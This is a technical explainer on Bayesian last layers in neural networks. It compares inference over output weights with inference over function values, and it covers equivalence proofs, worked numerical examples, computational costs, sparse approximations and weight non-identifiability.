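# Bayesian last layers: inference over output weights and inference over function values

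## What a Bayesian last layer is

A Bayesian last layer is a neural network with a probability distribution over the weights of its final layer and single values for all its other weights. Engineers use it to get error bars on a network's predictions with little more computation than the network itself requires. It combines deep learning with Bayesian linear regression, a statistical method that has exact formulas for its own uncertainty but can't find good input variables itself. Deep learning finds those variables, but normally produces a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty.

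The missing measure of uncertainty matters when somebody acts on the prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the example of a classifier with 95% confidence in the wrong class. People may well leave the prediction unquestioned, whereas a high uncertainty would have let a human intervene. The network computes the 95% from one setting of its weights, so although the figure looks like a measure of uncertainty, it doesn't reflect how many other settings would have fitted the training data just as well.

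### Features and output weights

Take a network trained for regression, where the outcome y is a number. For an input x, the last hidden layer produces D numbers, the features φ(x). The output layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = wᵀφ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_D φ_D(x)

The vector w holds the output weights. One feature is usually the constant 1, so that w includes the output bias. The only structural requirement in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) is that no nonlinear activation follows the output layer. In classification, each class has its own w, and f(x) is the score that goes into the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

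All the nonlinearity in x is now in φ, so with the hidden layers frozen, the model is a linear regression on D input variables computed by the network. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) work through the Bayesian treatment of this regression in the chapter *Regression* of the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The Bayesian version starts from a prior, a distribution over w that represents what the modeller assumes before seeing data. The usual prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_w². The likelihood is how probable the observed outcomes are for a given w. If outcomes scatter around f(x) with Gaussian noise of variance σ², a w whose function passes close to the data has a high likelihood. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution over w after seeing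 the data. The predictive distribution at a new input is the average of the predictions of all possible weight vectors, weighted by their posterior probability.

The textbook's example fits a straight line to three data points, so it has two weights, the intercept and the slope. The points determine the slope well and the intercept rather poorly. The posterior therefore leaves the slope almost at the value that best fits the data and pulls the intercept towards zero, where the prior is centred. The posterior over a last layer's weights behaves the same way in D dimensions.

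In this Gaussian model, the posterior mean is also the posterior's peak, and it equals the ridge regression solution, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus σ²/σ_w² times the sum of squared weights. If an ordinary network's output layer minimises this sum, its prediction therefore equals the mean prediction of its Bayesian counterpart, which also gives the uncertainty around that mean.

### Doubt about the function and noise in the outcome

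The width of the predictive distribution has two sources. The first is posterior uncertainty about w, which makes f(x) uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. The second is the noise variance σ², which would remain even if w were known exactly. For a new outcome, the two variances add. Fiedler and Lucia give separate formulas for the function value and the noisy target, a practice worth copying because a large noise term can hide a bad epistemic one. If the standard deviation of f(x) is 0.5 and that of the noise is 2, the next outcome has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 4) ≈ 2.06. Removing the epistemic part lowers this only to 2, a difference that few tests on observed outcomes would detect.

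If the features, prior and noise variance are fixed, an extra data point can never increase the variance of f(x) in this model. However, Gillis and Trappenberg call the division between "epistemic" uncertainty and "noise" a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the features. In a last layer, estimating σ² from the residuals treats any regularity that φ(x) cannot express as noise, even though better features would capture it.

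### Why stop at the last layer

Putting a distribution over every weight in the network gives a posterior with no closed form, and approximating it takes a lot of computation. A factorised variational method learns a separate mean and variance for each weight, which doubles the number of quantities to learn, and it needs repeated sampling at prediction time. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings from the posterior by a long random walk, takes even more computation.

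Inference over all of a network's weights is computationally demanding, even when the network is simplified by linearising it around its trained weights. For this linearised network, *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of order N³ + N²p and memory of order N², where N is the number of data points and p is the total number of weights. Inference over the last layer alone takes time of order D³ + ND² and memory of order D², where D is the number of features in that layer. With 512 features, the last layer needs a covariance matrix of about 262,000 entries, which takes up roughly a megabyte. A full covariance matrix for ten million weights would have 10¹⁴ entries and take up some 400 terabytes.

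In the linearised network, each weight's feature is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. For the output weights, these derivatives are φ(x). A Bayesian last layer keeps only these features, and with the same prior variance on every weight, dropping the others can only lower the variance of f(x). Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues conclude that Bayesian last layers understate epistemic uncertainty. They propose incorporating an estimate of the earlier layers' contribution into the D last-layer features, and prove that the resulting variance is never below that of the plain last layer.

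*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compares the same two linearised models and finds no loss of quality from using only the last layer. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the last layer's variance can be smaller than a bigger model's without being too small for the data. If it is too small, the builder can raise σ_w². But if the hidden layers map a familiar input and an unfamiliar one to the same φ(x), the last layer gives both the same prediction and the same error bar, whatever the value of σ_w².

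### The same model as a random function

So far the uncertain object has been a list of D weights. But w is random and f(x) = wᵀφ(x), so f is a random function, and one can describe its distribution without mentioning w. Under the prior every function value has mean zero. The covariance between the values at two inputs is

k(x, x′) = E[f(x)f(x′)] = φ(x)ᵀ E[wwᵀ] φ(x′) = σ_w² φ(x)ᵀφ(x′).

Each function value is a weighted sum of the same Gaussian weights, so any finite set of these values is jointly Gaussian. By definition, the function is therefore a Gaussian process, and k is its kernel. Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues (2019) use this kernel in *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes*.

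Suppose D = 2 and σ_w² = 1, and three inputs have features (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 2). Under the kernel, the first two function values have prior variances 5 and 4 and covariance 2, so their correlation is about 0.45, and observing one changes the prediction for the other. The third feature vector is the sum of the first two, so the third function value must be the sum of the first two in every draw of w. In general, D features allow at most D independent directions of variation, however many inputs there are. Gaussian processes with other kernels need not have this limit. For example, the squared exponential kernel, under which covariance decays smoothly with the distance between inputs, corresponds to infinitely many features.

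Weight-space inference computes or approximates the posterior over w, and function-space inference does the same for the values of f at chosen inputs. For fixed features, a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the two give identical predictions, but the arithmetic differs, using a D × D matrix in weight space and an N × N matrix in function space.

The notation below holds throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
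|---|---|---|
| D | number of features | a number |
| N | number of data points | a number |
| φ(x) | features of input x | D |
| w | output weights | D |
| f(x) | function value, wᵀφ(x) | a number |
| y | observed outcomes, f(x) plus noise | N |
| σ² | noise variance | a number |
| σ_w² | prior variance of each output weight | a number |
| Φ | feature matrix, one row φ(x)ᵀ per training input | N × D |
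| K | kernel matrix on the training inputs, σ_w² ΦΦᵀ | N × N |

### Comparing distributions, approximating them, and learning in sequence

When the model is not linear and Gaussian, as in classification, the posterior has no exact formula and must be approximated. Choosing an approximation requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another, usually the KL divergence. KL(q‖p) is the average under q of log q − log p. It is zero when q and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. For two Gaussians with equal variance s² whose means are a distance d apart, it equals d²/(2s²), so the same shift in mean gives a larger divergence when the variance is smaller. A shift of 1 gives a divergence of 0.5 when both variances are 1, and 50 when both are 0.01.

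Variational inference picks a manageable family of distributions, often Gaussians, and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior in this sense. Nobody can compute that distance directly, since it involves the unknown posterior, but there is an equivalent quantity that one can compute:

log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | w)] − KL(q(w)‖p(w))

The first term on the right rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalises departure from the prior. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the posterior, so raising the right-hand side brings q closer to the posterior. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) build their method on this bound in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*. For regression, they note that the gap is zero when q equals the posterior. For classification, they use a looser bound that avoids random sampling, and the gap remains.

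Continual learning is the problem of learning tasks one after another without full access to the earlier data. Ordinary training does this badly because adjusting the weights for a new task overwrites what the old task needed, and performance on the old task collapses. This is called catastrophic forgetting. A posterior looks like a natural defence, because it records what the earlier data implied and how firmly, and a KL penalty can keep later training close to it. Titsias and colleagues give each task its own output weights on top of shared hidden layers. For each finished task, they store a posterior over function values at a few inputs, called inducing points. Storing the posterior at all N training inputs would take memory of order N² per task, plus the inputs themselves.

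### Where the idea came from

Bayesian regression on fixed features and its function-space version are both much older than deep learning. Rasmussen and Williams trace Gaussian process prediction for time series to the 1940s and its use as a general regression method to work such as O'Hagan's in 1978. Radford Neal's study of infinitely wide neural networks in the 1990s linked these networks to Gaussian processes and inspired machine learning researchers to use them.

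Choosing the kernel remained difficult, and one solution was to have a network learn it. In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a deep network on 12,000 unlabelled face images, then fitted a Gaussian process to its top-layer features to predict how far each face was rotated. With fine-tuning and 100 labelled images, the root mean squared error was 15.3, compared with 16.3 for a Gaussian process on raw pixels with 1,000 labels. Their model was closely related to a Bayesian last layer but was not one, because its kernel was a squared exponential on the features. Lazaro Gredilla and Figueiras Vidal (2010) came closer in *Marginalized Neural Network Mixtures for Large-Scale Regression*. They averaged over the output weights of a mixture of networks, with the same amount of computation as fast approximations to Gaussian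 processes.

Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015) introduced the modern version in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to tune the settings of large models by predicting which setting to try next, but the Gaussian processes then in use took time that grew with the cube of the number of trials. So they trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its output layer with a Bayesian linear regression. Their network had three hidden layers of about 50 units, so the matrix to invert is about 50 × 50 however many trials there are. Others used the model in reinforcement learning and active learning, usually calling it the "neural linear model", and Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, ran what they believed to be its first systematic test on plain regression.

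### What the builder has to decide

How to train the features is the least settled question. Snoek and colleagues trained them for prediction alone. They also tried maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data after averaging over w, and got similar results with more computation. Ober and Rasmussen object that training a network only to predict does not favour features that are useful for uncertainty away from the data. Harrison and colleagues warn that when the marginal likelihood is maximised, flexible features can make the posterior far too narrow. Their variational method can train the features and posterior together or keep the features of an already trained network fixed.

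Rectified linear units, the standard activation function, have no upper limit on their output, and Snoek and colleagues found that they could produce enormous error bars. With tanh units, every feature lies between −1 and 1, so the prior variance of f(x) cannot exceed σ_w²D.

σ_w² and σ² also need tuning, even though simplicity is much of the model's appeal. When Ober and Rasmussen tuned neither these settings nor the training procedure, each of their two-layer variants assigned significantly lower probability to held-out outcomes on at least one data set.

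The third decision is how to approximate the posterior. Classification requires an approximation, but regression with Gaussian noise and frozen features does not. The main options are variational inference and the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the loss there.

If more tasks are coming, the builder must also decide what to keep from each one. A mean and covariance for w take D + D² numbers and require no stored inputs, but they describe weights on a specific set of features, and further training of the hidden layers changes those features. Function values at stored inputs keep their meaning when the features change, but they require keeping some of the old data.

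## Computing the posterior over weights and over function values

For regression with frozen hidden layers and Gaussian noise, the posteriors over output weights and over function values both have exact formulas. These formulas treat the features, the prior variance σ_w² and the noise variance σ² as known.

### Over the weights

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, so their logarithms add. Leaving out constants that do not depend on w,

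log p(w | y) = −‖y − Φw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2σ_w²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries. Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms gives

log p(w | y) = −½ wᵀ(I/σ_w² + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)w + wᵀΦᵀy/σ²

where I is the identity matrix. This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian. To find its mean and covariance, call the matrix in brackets A and complete the square. The expression −½(w − μ_w)ᵀA(w − μ_w) has the same quadratic and linear terms if Aμ_w = Φᵀy/σ². Hence

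A = I/σ_w² + ΦᵀΦ/σ²

μ_w = A⁻¹Φᵀy/σ²

Σ_w = A⁻¹

A is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. The prior contributes I/σ_w², and each data point adds φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ/σ², which raises the precision only along that point's feature vector. w keeps its prior variance in any direction orthogonal to every training point's feature vector. The prior term also makes A invertible when there are fewer data points than features, when ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Fiedler and Lucia use the same formulas but give the output bias a flat prior, which sets the bias's entry in I/σ_w² to zero. They expect this to make a negligible difference in practice.

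The prediction f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw is linear in w, so it is Gaussian too, with

mean φ(x)ᵀμ_w and variance φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x).

### Over the function values

Under the prior, the function value f(x) at a new input x and the N observed outcomes are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The outcomes have covariance matrix C = K + σ²I, because independent noise adds σ² only to the diagonal entries. The vector k_x = σ_w²Φφ(x) contains the N covariances between f(x) and the outcomes. The prior variance of f(x) is k(x, x).

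To condition f(x) on y, split it into a part that y determines and a remainder:

f(x) = k_xᵀC⁻¹y + r

The covariance between r and y is k_xᵀ − k_xᵀC⁻¹C = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so observing y gives no information about r. Once y is known, the determined part is just a number and all the remaining uncertainty is in r. The posterior of f(x) therefore has

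mean k_xᵀC⁻¹y and variance k(x, x) − k_xᵀC⁻¹k_x.

The variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the data. The textbook chapter *Regression* points out that it depends on the training inputs but not on the outcomes. The same is true in weight space, since A doesn't contain y. Outcomes far from the fitted function can therefore widen the error bars only by changing the estimates of σ² and σ_w².

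### Why the answers agree

The two methods must agree because f(x) is a fixed linear function of w, so both apply Bayes' rule to the same joint distribution of weights, function values and outcomes. Working through the algebra is still useful because it lets a builder replace one matrix with the other in the middle of a calculation.

Start by multiplying Φᵀ by C, using K = σ_w²ΦΦᵀ:

ΦᵀC/σ² = σ_w²ΦᵀΦΦᵀ/σ² + Φᵀ = σ_w²AΦᵀ

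Multiplying by A⁻¹ on the left and C⁻¹ on the right gives

A⁻¹Φᵀ/σ² = σ_w²ΦᵀC⁻¹

We multiply both sides by φ(x)ᵀ on the left and by y on the right. The left side becomes φ(x)ᵀμ_w, the mean from weight space, and the right side becomes k_xᵀC⁻¹y, the mean from function space.

For the variances, write out A⁻¹A = I:

A⁻¹/σ_w² + (A⁻¹Φᵀ/σ²)Φ = I

Replace the bracket with σ_w²ΦᵀC⁻¹ and rearrange:

A⁻¹ = σ_w²I − σ_w⁴ΦᵀC⁻¹Φ

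This is the Woodbury identity, or matrix inversion lemma, for this model. With φ(x)ᵀ on the left and φ(x) on the right, it becomes

φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀC⁻¹k_x

so the variances agree as well. The argument covers any training set and any fixed features. It also extends to a Gaussian prior under which the weights have different variances or are correlated, with the prior's covariance matrix in place of σ_w²I.

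### Two data points, both ways

Suppose the features are φ(x) = (1, x), so w contains an intercept and a slope. Let σ_w² = σ² = 1, and let the data be y = 1 at x = 0 and y = 2 at x = 1. The feature matrix Φ then has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). We want to predict f(2), where φ(2) = (1, 2).

In weight space:

1. ΦᵀΦ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Adding the identity gives A, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) and determinant 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.
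2. A⁻¹ is therefore 1/5 times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3). The intercept has variance 0.4, the slope has variance 0.6, and their covariance is −0.2.
3. Φᵀy = (1 + 2, 0 + 2) = (3, 2).
4. μ_w = (1/5)(2 × 3 − 2, −3 + 3 × 2) = (0.8, 0.6).
5. The mean of f(2) is 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.0.
6. A⁻¹φ(2) = (1/5)(2 − 2, −1 + 6) = (0, 1), so the variance is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.0.

In function space:

1. K = ΦΦᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the noise gives C, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and determinant 5.
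2. C⁻¹ is 1/5 times the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2).
3. The covariances of f(2) with the two outcomes are k_x = Φφ(2) = (1, 3), and its prior variance is 1 + 4 = 5.
4. C⁻¹k_x = (1/5)(3 − 3, −1 + 6) = (0, 1).
5. The mean of f(2) is 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.0.
6. The variance is 5 − (1 × 0 + 3 × 1) = 2.0.

A new noisy outcome at x = 2 would have variance 2.0 + 1 = 3.0. The straight line through both points predicts 3 at x = 2, but the prior lowers the prediction to 2.

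The vector (0, 1) in step 4 of the function-space calculation contains the coefficients of the two outcomes in the predicted mean at x = 2, so the outcome at x = 0 has no effect on that mean. This is harder to see in weight space, where raising the outcome at x = 0 by 1 raises the intercept by 0.4 and lowers the slope by 0.2, and the two changes cancel at x = 2.

The marginal likelihood, which many practitioners maximise to choose σ² and σ_w², is also the same in both forms. The function-space form contains the term yᵀC⁻¹y, which is 1.4 here. The weight-space form that Fiedler and Lucia use replaces this term with the sum of squared residuals divided by σ² plus the sum of squared weights divided by σ_w². The residuals are 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. The matrix in each form has determinant 5, so both give log p(y) = −½(1.4 + log 5 + 2 log 2π) ≈ −3.34.

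### What each computation costs

The counts below leave out constant factors.

| | Over weights | Over function values |
|---|---|---|
| Building the matrix | ND² | N²D |
| Inverting it | D³ | N³ |
| Memory for it | D² | N² |
| Variance at one new input, given φ(x) or k_x | D² | N² |

With N data points and D features, building and inverting the matrix takes D²(N + D) operations over weights and N²(N + D) over function values. The second count is (N/D)² times the first, so inference over weights takes fewer operations when N > D and more when N < D.

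An image network might have 2,048 features and 1.28 million training images. If the outcome is a number, so that the formulas are exact, weight space takes about 5.4 × 10¹² operations, nearly all of them to build ΦᵀΦ. Function space takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁸, or 390,000 times as many. On hardware that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, weight space takes about a twentieth of a second and function space almost six hours. In single precision, the D × D matrix takes up 17 megabytes and the N × N matrix 6.6 terabytes. Weight space also needs less memory for the features, because ΦᵀΦ and Φᵀy are sums over data points, so a program can add them up batch by batch and discard each batch's features afterwards.

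With the same network and only 100 labelled images, working in function space takes about 400 times less computation. However, computing the posterior over weights doesn't require inverting a D × D matrix. When features outnumber data points, *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues, 2025) uses the Woodbury identity to compute the weight posterior through an N × N matrix, so the computation for the inversion scales with the smaller of D³ and N³. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead write their corrected last layer as a Gaussian process with an N × N matrix to invert, then rearrange the formula so that only a D × D inverse remains.

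For a kernel with infinitely many features, such as the squared exponential, exact inference has to use function values. Weight-space inference approximates the kernel with a finite number of features, and in the random-feature method that Do and colleagues describe, the kernel error shrinks only as the inverse square root of that number. A Bayesian last layer avoids this error because its model has only D features to begin with.

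Some applications need complete functions drawn from the posterior. In Bayesian optimisation, for example, a program can draw one function and then try the input where that function is highest. A single draw of w in weight space gives the function's value at every input, whereas drawing values at T inputs in function space requires factorising a T × T covariance matrix, which takes time of order T³. A mixed method described by Do and colleagues draws a function from the prior by sampling its weights, then adds the correction k_xᵀC⁻¹(y − f − ε). Here f is the vector of the drawn function's values at the training inputs, and ε is a fresh draw of the noise. For a last layer, the result is an exact draw from the posterior.

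### Converting one posterior into the other

Let Z be a set of M inputs and Φ_Z the M × D matrix of their features. The function values at Z are Φ_Z w. If w is Gaussian with mean μ_w and covariance Σ_w, these values are Gaussian with

mean Φ_Z μ_w and covariance Φ_Z Σ_w Φ_Zᵀ.

The formula holds for any Gaussian over the weights, including an approximate one from variational inference or the Laplace approximation. Titsias and colleagues train on each task in weight space, then use this formula to compute the summary they keep. They store the covariance as a factor Φ_Z L_w, where L_w L_wᵀ = Σ_w.

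In the two-point example, taking Z to be the training inputs 0 and 1 gives means 0.8 and 1.4, variances 0.4 and 0.6, and covariance 0.2. This conversion is reversible because the intercept is f(0) and the slope is f(1) − f(0). The slope therefore has mean 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 and variance 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, as before.

In general, the way back exists when Φ_Z has rank D, meaning that Z includes D inputs with linearly independent features. Then

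w = (Φ_ZᵀΦ_Z)⁻¹Φ_Zᵀ f_Z

where f_Z holds the function values at Z. With 2,048 features and 200 stored inputs, at least 1,848 directions in weight space remain undetermined, and something else, usually the prior, has to fill them in. Even with full rank, the reversal can be fragile. If Z consisted of 1 and 1.01, the slope would be the difference between the two values divided by 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in one stored value would become an error of 0.1 in the slope.

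With more than D inputs, the function values can't all vary independently. For example, every straight line satisfies f(2) = 2f(1) − f(0), so a Gaussian over these three values corresponds to a distribution over w only if it puts all its probability on values that satisfy this equation. A method that fits the three values freely can return a Gaussian that no distribution over w could produce.

### What breaks exactness

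Rounding can make the two computations give different variances, even though they are mathematically equivalent. The function-space variance is a difference between two numbers that may be large and nearly equal. Suppose the prior variance is 10,000 and the true posterior variance is 0.0001. Single-precision numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so the computed variance may be zero or negative. The weight-space computation can avoid this subtraction by using a Cholesky factorisation A = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular. The variance is then the sum of squares of the entries of v, where v solves Lv = φ(x). *A Note on the Stability of the Sherman-Morrison-Woodbury Formula* (2025) bounds the error of the identity in terms of the errors in the inverses it uses. Here one of those inverses, that of I/σ_w², is trivial, so the accuracy depends on how well the program inverts C.

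In classification, the log of the logistic or softmax likelihood is not quadratic in w, so the posterior is not Gaussian. The exact posterior over weights still implies the exact posterior over function values, because f(x) is still φ(x)ᵀw, but approximations to the two can differ. Titsias and colleagues fit a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix over the weights as a fast substitute for fitting one over all N function values, which would take time of order N³ at every optimisation step. In binary classification, each data point's likelihood depends on w only through one function value, so the fit needs only a one-dimensional integral per data point.

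Full covariance matrices become impractical when there are many classes. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, there are about two million output weights, and their joint covariance matrix would take up 17 terabytes. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* reports that large models and large numbers of classes force Laplace methods to use diagonal or Kronecker-factored covariances (the latter built from products of smaller matrices), which hurts performance. In the two-point example, keeping the variances 0.4 and 0.6 but dropping the covariance of −0.2 raises the variance at x = 2 from 2.0 to 2.8. Treating the weights as independent is different from treating the function values as independent, so dropping covariances gives different answers in the two spaces. A prior set directly on functions also changes the answer, unless some Gaussian over w reproduces it.

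Inducing points are the usual way to reduce computation in function space. The method fits a Gaussian to the function values at M inputs and uses the prior to extend it to the rest of the function. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020) explain in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* that this replaces K with a matrix of rank at most M, takes time of order NM², and is exact when the replacement equals K. A last layer's K has rank at most D, so D inducing points with linearly independent features are always enough for an exact result. The time is then of order ND², the same as for building the matrix in weight space.

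With fewer points, the approximation usually has some error, and its variance can be too large or too small. In the two-point example with a single inducing point at x = 1, the Gaussian for f(1) that brings the whole approximation closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence has mean 1.43 and variance 0.57. Extending it to other inputs with the prior gives a variance of 0.64 at x = 0, above the exact value of 0.4, and 1.79 at x = 2, below the exact value of 2.0. In a simulation with 5,000 data points and a squared exponential kernel, *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2021) found the approximation virtually indistinguishable from the exact posterior with 80 inducing variables, which were weighted combinations of function values. With 40, the mean was too smooth and the error bars were far too wide.

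A builder can check whether M is large enough without computing the exact posterior. Burt and colleagues warn against adding points only until the variational lower bound on log p(y) stops rising, because it may have stopped only because the latest point was badly placed. They recommend also computing an upper bound on log p(y), which also takes time of order NM². The gap between the bounds is at least as large as the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior. If the gap is 0.005 or less, their results guarantee that at every input the approximate mean is within a tenth of a standard deviation of the exact mean, and the approximate variance is within 18% of the exact variance.

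## When different weights give the same function

The main theoretical argument for inference over function values is that a neural network's weights are not identifiable, because many weight settings give exactly the same function. Predictions depend only on the function. A posterior over weights therefore also describes differences in the weights that don't affect predictions, and an approximate posterior can describe those differences wrongly.

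*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses a network with two weights, f(x) = w₁ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) give the same function, because halving w₁ cancels the effect of doubling w₂. Yet a Gaussian posterior centred on (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each weight, has a density 12 times as high at (1, 1) as at (0.5, 2). In August 2026 slides for a PhD school at the Technical University of Denmark, Søren Hauberg, who worked on the paper, argues that such a posterior violates the basic rules of probability because it gives one function several density values.

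Weight-space inference isn't wrong just because different weights can give the same function. The probability of a set of functions is the total probability of all the weights that produce them, and this is well defined however the density varies among those weights. The exact posterior density can also differ between weights that give the same function. The two settings have the same likelihood, but a Gaussian prior centred on zero gives (1, 1) a higher density because its squared weights add up to less. The lack of identifiability can still make approximations worse, and how much worse depends on which redundancies the model has.

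### Sources of redundancy

| Source | Change that leaves the predictions the same | Possible with frozen hidden layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Swap two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights | No |
| Sign flip (tanh units) | Reverse the sign of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights | No |
| Rescaling (ReLU units) | Multiply a unit's bias and incoming weights by c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c | No |
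| Change of basis | Replace φ with Rφ and w with R⁻ᵀw, for an invertible matrix R | No |
| Linearly dependent features | Add to w a vector v for which vᵀφ(x) = 0 at every x | Yes |
| Softmax shift | Add the same vector to the output weights of every class | Yes |

A layer of 50 units can be ordered in 50! ways. A network with three such layers, about the size that Snoek and colleagues used, therefore has roughly 3 × 10¹⁹³ equivalent weight settings from permutations alone for almost every function it can represent. Rescaling is continuous, so it gives infinitely many.

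For the last hidden layer, the first three rows are special cases of the fourth. The function stays the same because

(R⁻ᵀw)ᵀRφ(x) = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ(x) = wᵀφ(x).

For a permutation, R is a permutation matrix, and for rescaling or sign flips it is diagonal. A ReLU layer generally can't produce Rφ for any other R by adjusting its own weights, but a linear layer just before the output can. Another way to produce Rφ is to transform the features before fitting the last layer, for example to make them uncorrelated.

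### What remains when the hidden layers are frozen

The first four changes require the features to change along with w. A Bayesian last layer keeps the features fixed, which rules these changes out. With features (1, x), for example, the weights (0.8, 0.6) give the line 0.8 + 0.6x. Swapping the weights gives a different function, 0.6 + 0.8x.

If the features are fixed and linearly independent, different settings of w always give different functions. The function's values at D inputs with linearly independent feature vectors determine w, by the formula in the previous section. In *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) suggest testing for linear independence by finding D such inputs. A builder can do this by checking whether the feature matrix has rank D on a large set of inputs, which don't need labels.

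A real network can fail this test if two hidden units have learned the same feature, or if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, so that its output weight has no effect. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues looked for such redundancy in ReLU networks with one hidden layer (*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, 2026). They grouped units with similar outputs on the training data and checked whether some combination of a group's units was constant across all the data points. Such a combination duplicates the constant feature that supplies the output bias. These redundancies became more common as the networks grew, and appeared in nearly every posterior sample of the larger networks' weights.

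Two features that differ very slightly pass the test but cause almost the same problems for an approximation as exact copies, so the small singular values of the feature matrix are worth checking as well as its rank. Having too little data is a separate problem. A set of 100 images cannot determine 2,048 output weights, but two weight settings that give the same outputs on those images can still give different outputs on others.

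In classification, different weights can give the same probabilities even when the features are independent, because softmax is unchanged when the same amount is added to every class's score. The weights are then identifiable from the scores but not from the probabilities.

### KL divergence over weights and over functions

Variational inference penalises the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the prior. When different weights give the same function, this penalty can differ depending on whether it is computed over weights or functions. For example, f(x) = (w₁ + w₂)x has two identical features. Suppose the prior over its weights is N(0, I) and the approximate posterior is N((1, −1), I). The KL divergence between two Gaussians with covariance I is half the squared distance between their means, so over weights it is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1 nat. But the function depends only on w₁ + w₂,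 which has mean 0 and variance 2 under both distributions, so the divergence over functions is 0.

Burt and colleagues put this in general form. If the prior and the approximate posterior use the same map from weights to functions, then

KL over functions ≤ KL over weights,

and the two are equal if the map is one-to-one. The inequality follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result by which passing two random variables through the same function can never make their distributions easier to tell apart. If the map is one-to-one, one can also recover the weights from the function, so the inequality holds in the other direction too.

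The KL over weights equals the KL over functions plus the average KL between the two distributions of the weights once the function is known. In the example, the function determines w₁ + w₂ but leaves w₁ − w₂ free, so w₁ − w₂ has no effect on predictions. It still accounts for the whole penalty, because it has variance 2 under both distributions but mean 2 under one and 0 under the other, which gives 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 nat.

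The two divergences can also be equal when the map is not one-to-one. If the approximate posterior is N((1, 1), I) instead, the KL over weights is still 1. Now w₁ + w₂ has mean 2 and variance 2, so the KL over functions is also 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.

The expected log likelihood depends on the weights only through the function, so replacing the weight penalty with the function penalty gives a lower bound on log p(y) that is at least as high. This helps when weights are redundant but makes no difference for a last layer with independent features. Burt and colleagues conclude that, in that case, successful methods using the same family of distributions should find the same approximate posterior in either space, and they propose regression on fixed features as a benchmark for function-space methods. If the prior and the approximate posterior come from different models, the comparison no longer applies,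 and the divergence over functions may be infinite.

### Duplicate features and independent weights

*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much duplicate features harm the mean-field approximation, in which the approximate posterior treats the weights as independent. In the paper's simplest model, all D features are identical and f is the average of D weights. Each weight has a prior variance proportional to D, so f has the same prior whatever D is. Adding copies of the feature therefore doesn't change predictions under the exact posterior.

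Suppose that f has prior variance 1, the noise variance is 1 and there are N data points. The exact posterior variance of f is 1/(1 + N). The mean-field Gaussian closest to the exact posterior takes each weight's precision from the diagonal of the precision matrix A, and under it the variance of f is

1/(1 + N/D).

Under mean-field inference, D copies of the feature thus widen the error bars as much as dividing the number of data points by D would. With ten data points, the exact variance is 0.09, but mean-field inference gives 0.5 with ten copies and 0.91 with 100, which is almost the prior variance. The closest mean-field Gaussian still has the same mean as the exact posterior, so in this model the collapse to the prior that Kurle and colleagues describe affects only the error bars.

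The mean-field family contains a distribution that predicts correctly. If every weight has variance D/(1 + N), then f has the correct variance, 1/(1 + N). However, the weights can move in D − 1 independent directions without changing f, and the exact posterior keeps the prior variance D in each of them. With ten data points, the distribution that predicts correctly has a variance 11 times too small in each of these directions, which adds a penalty of 0.74 nats per direction to the weight-space objective.

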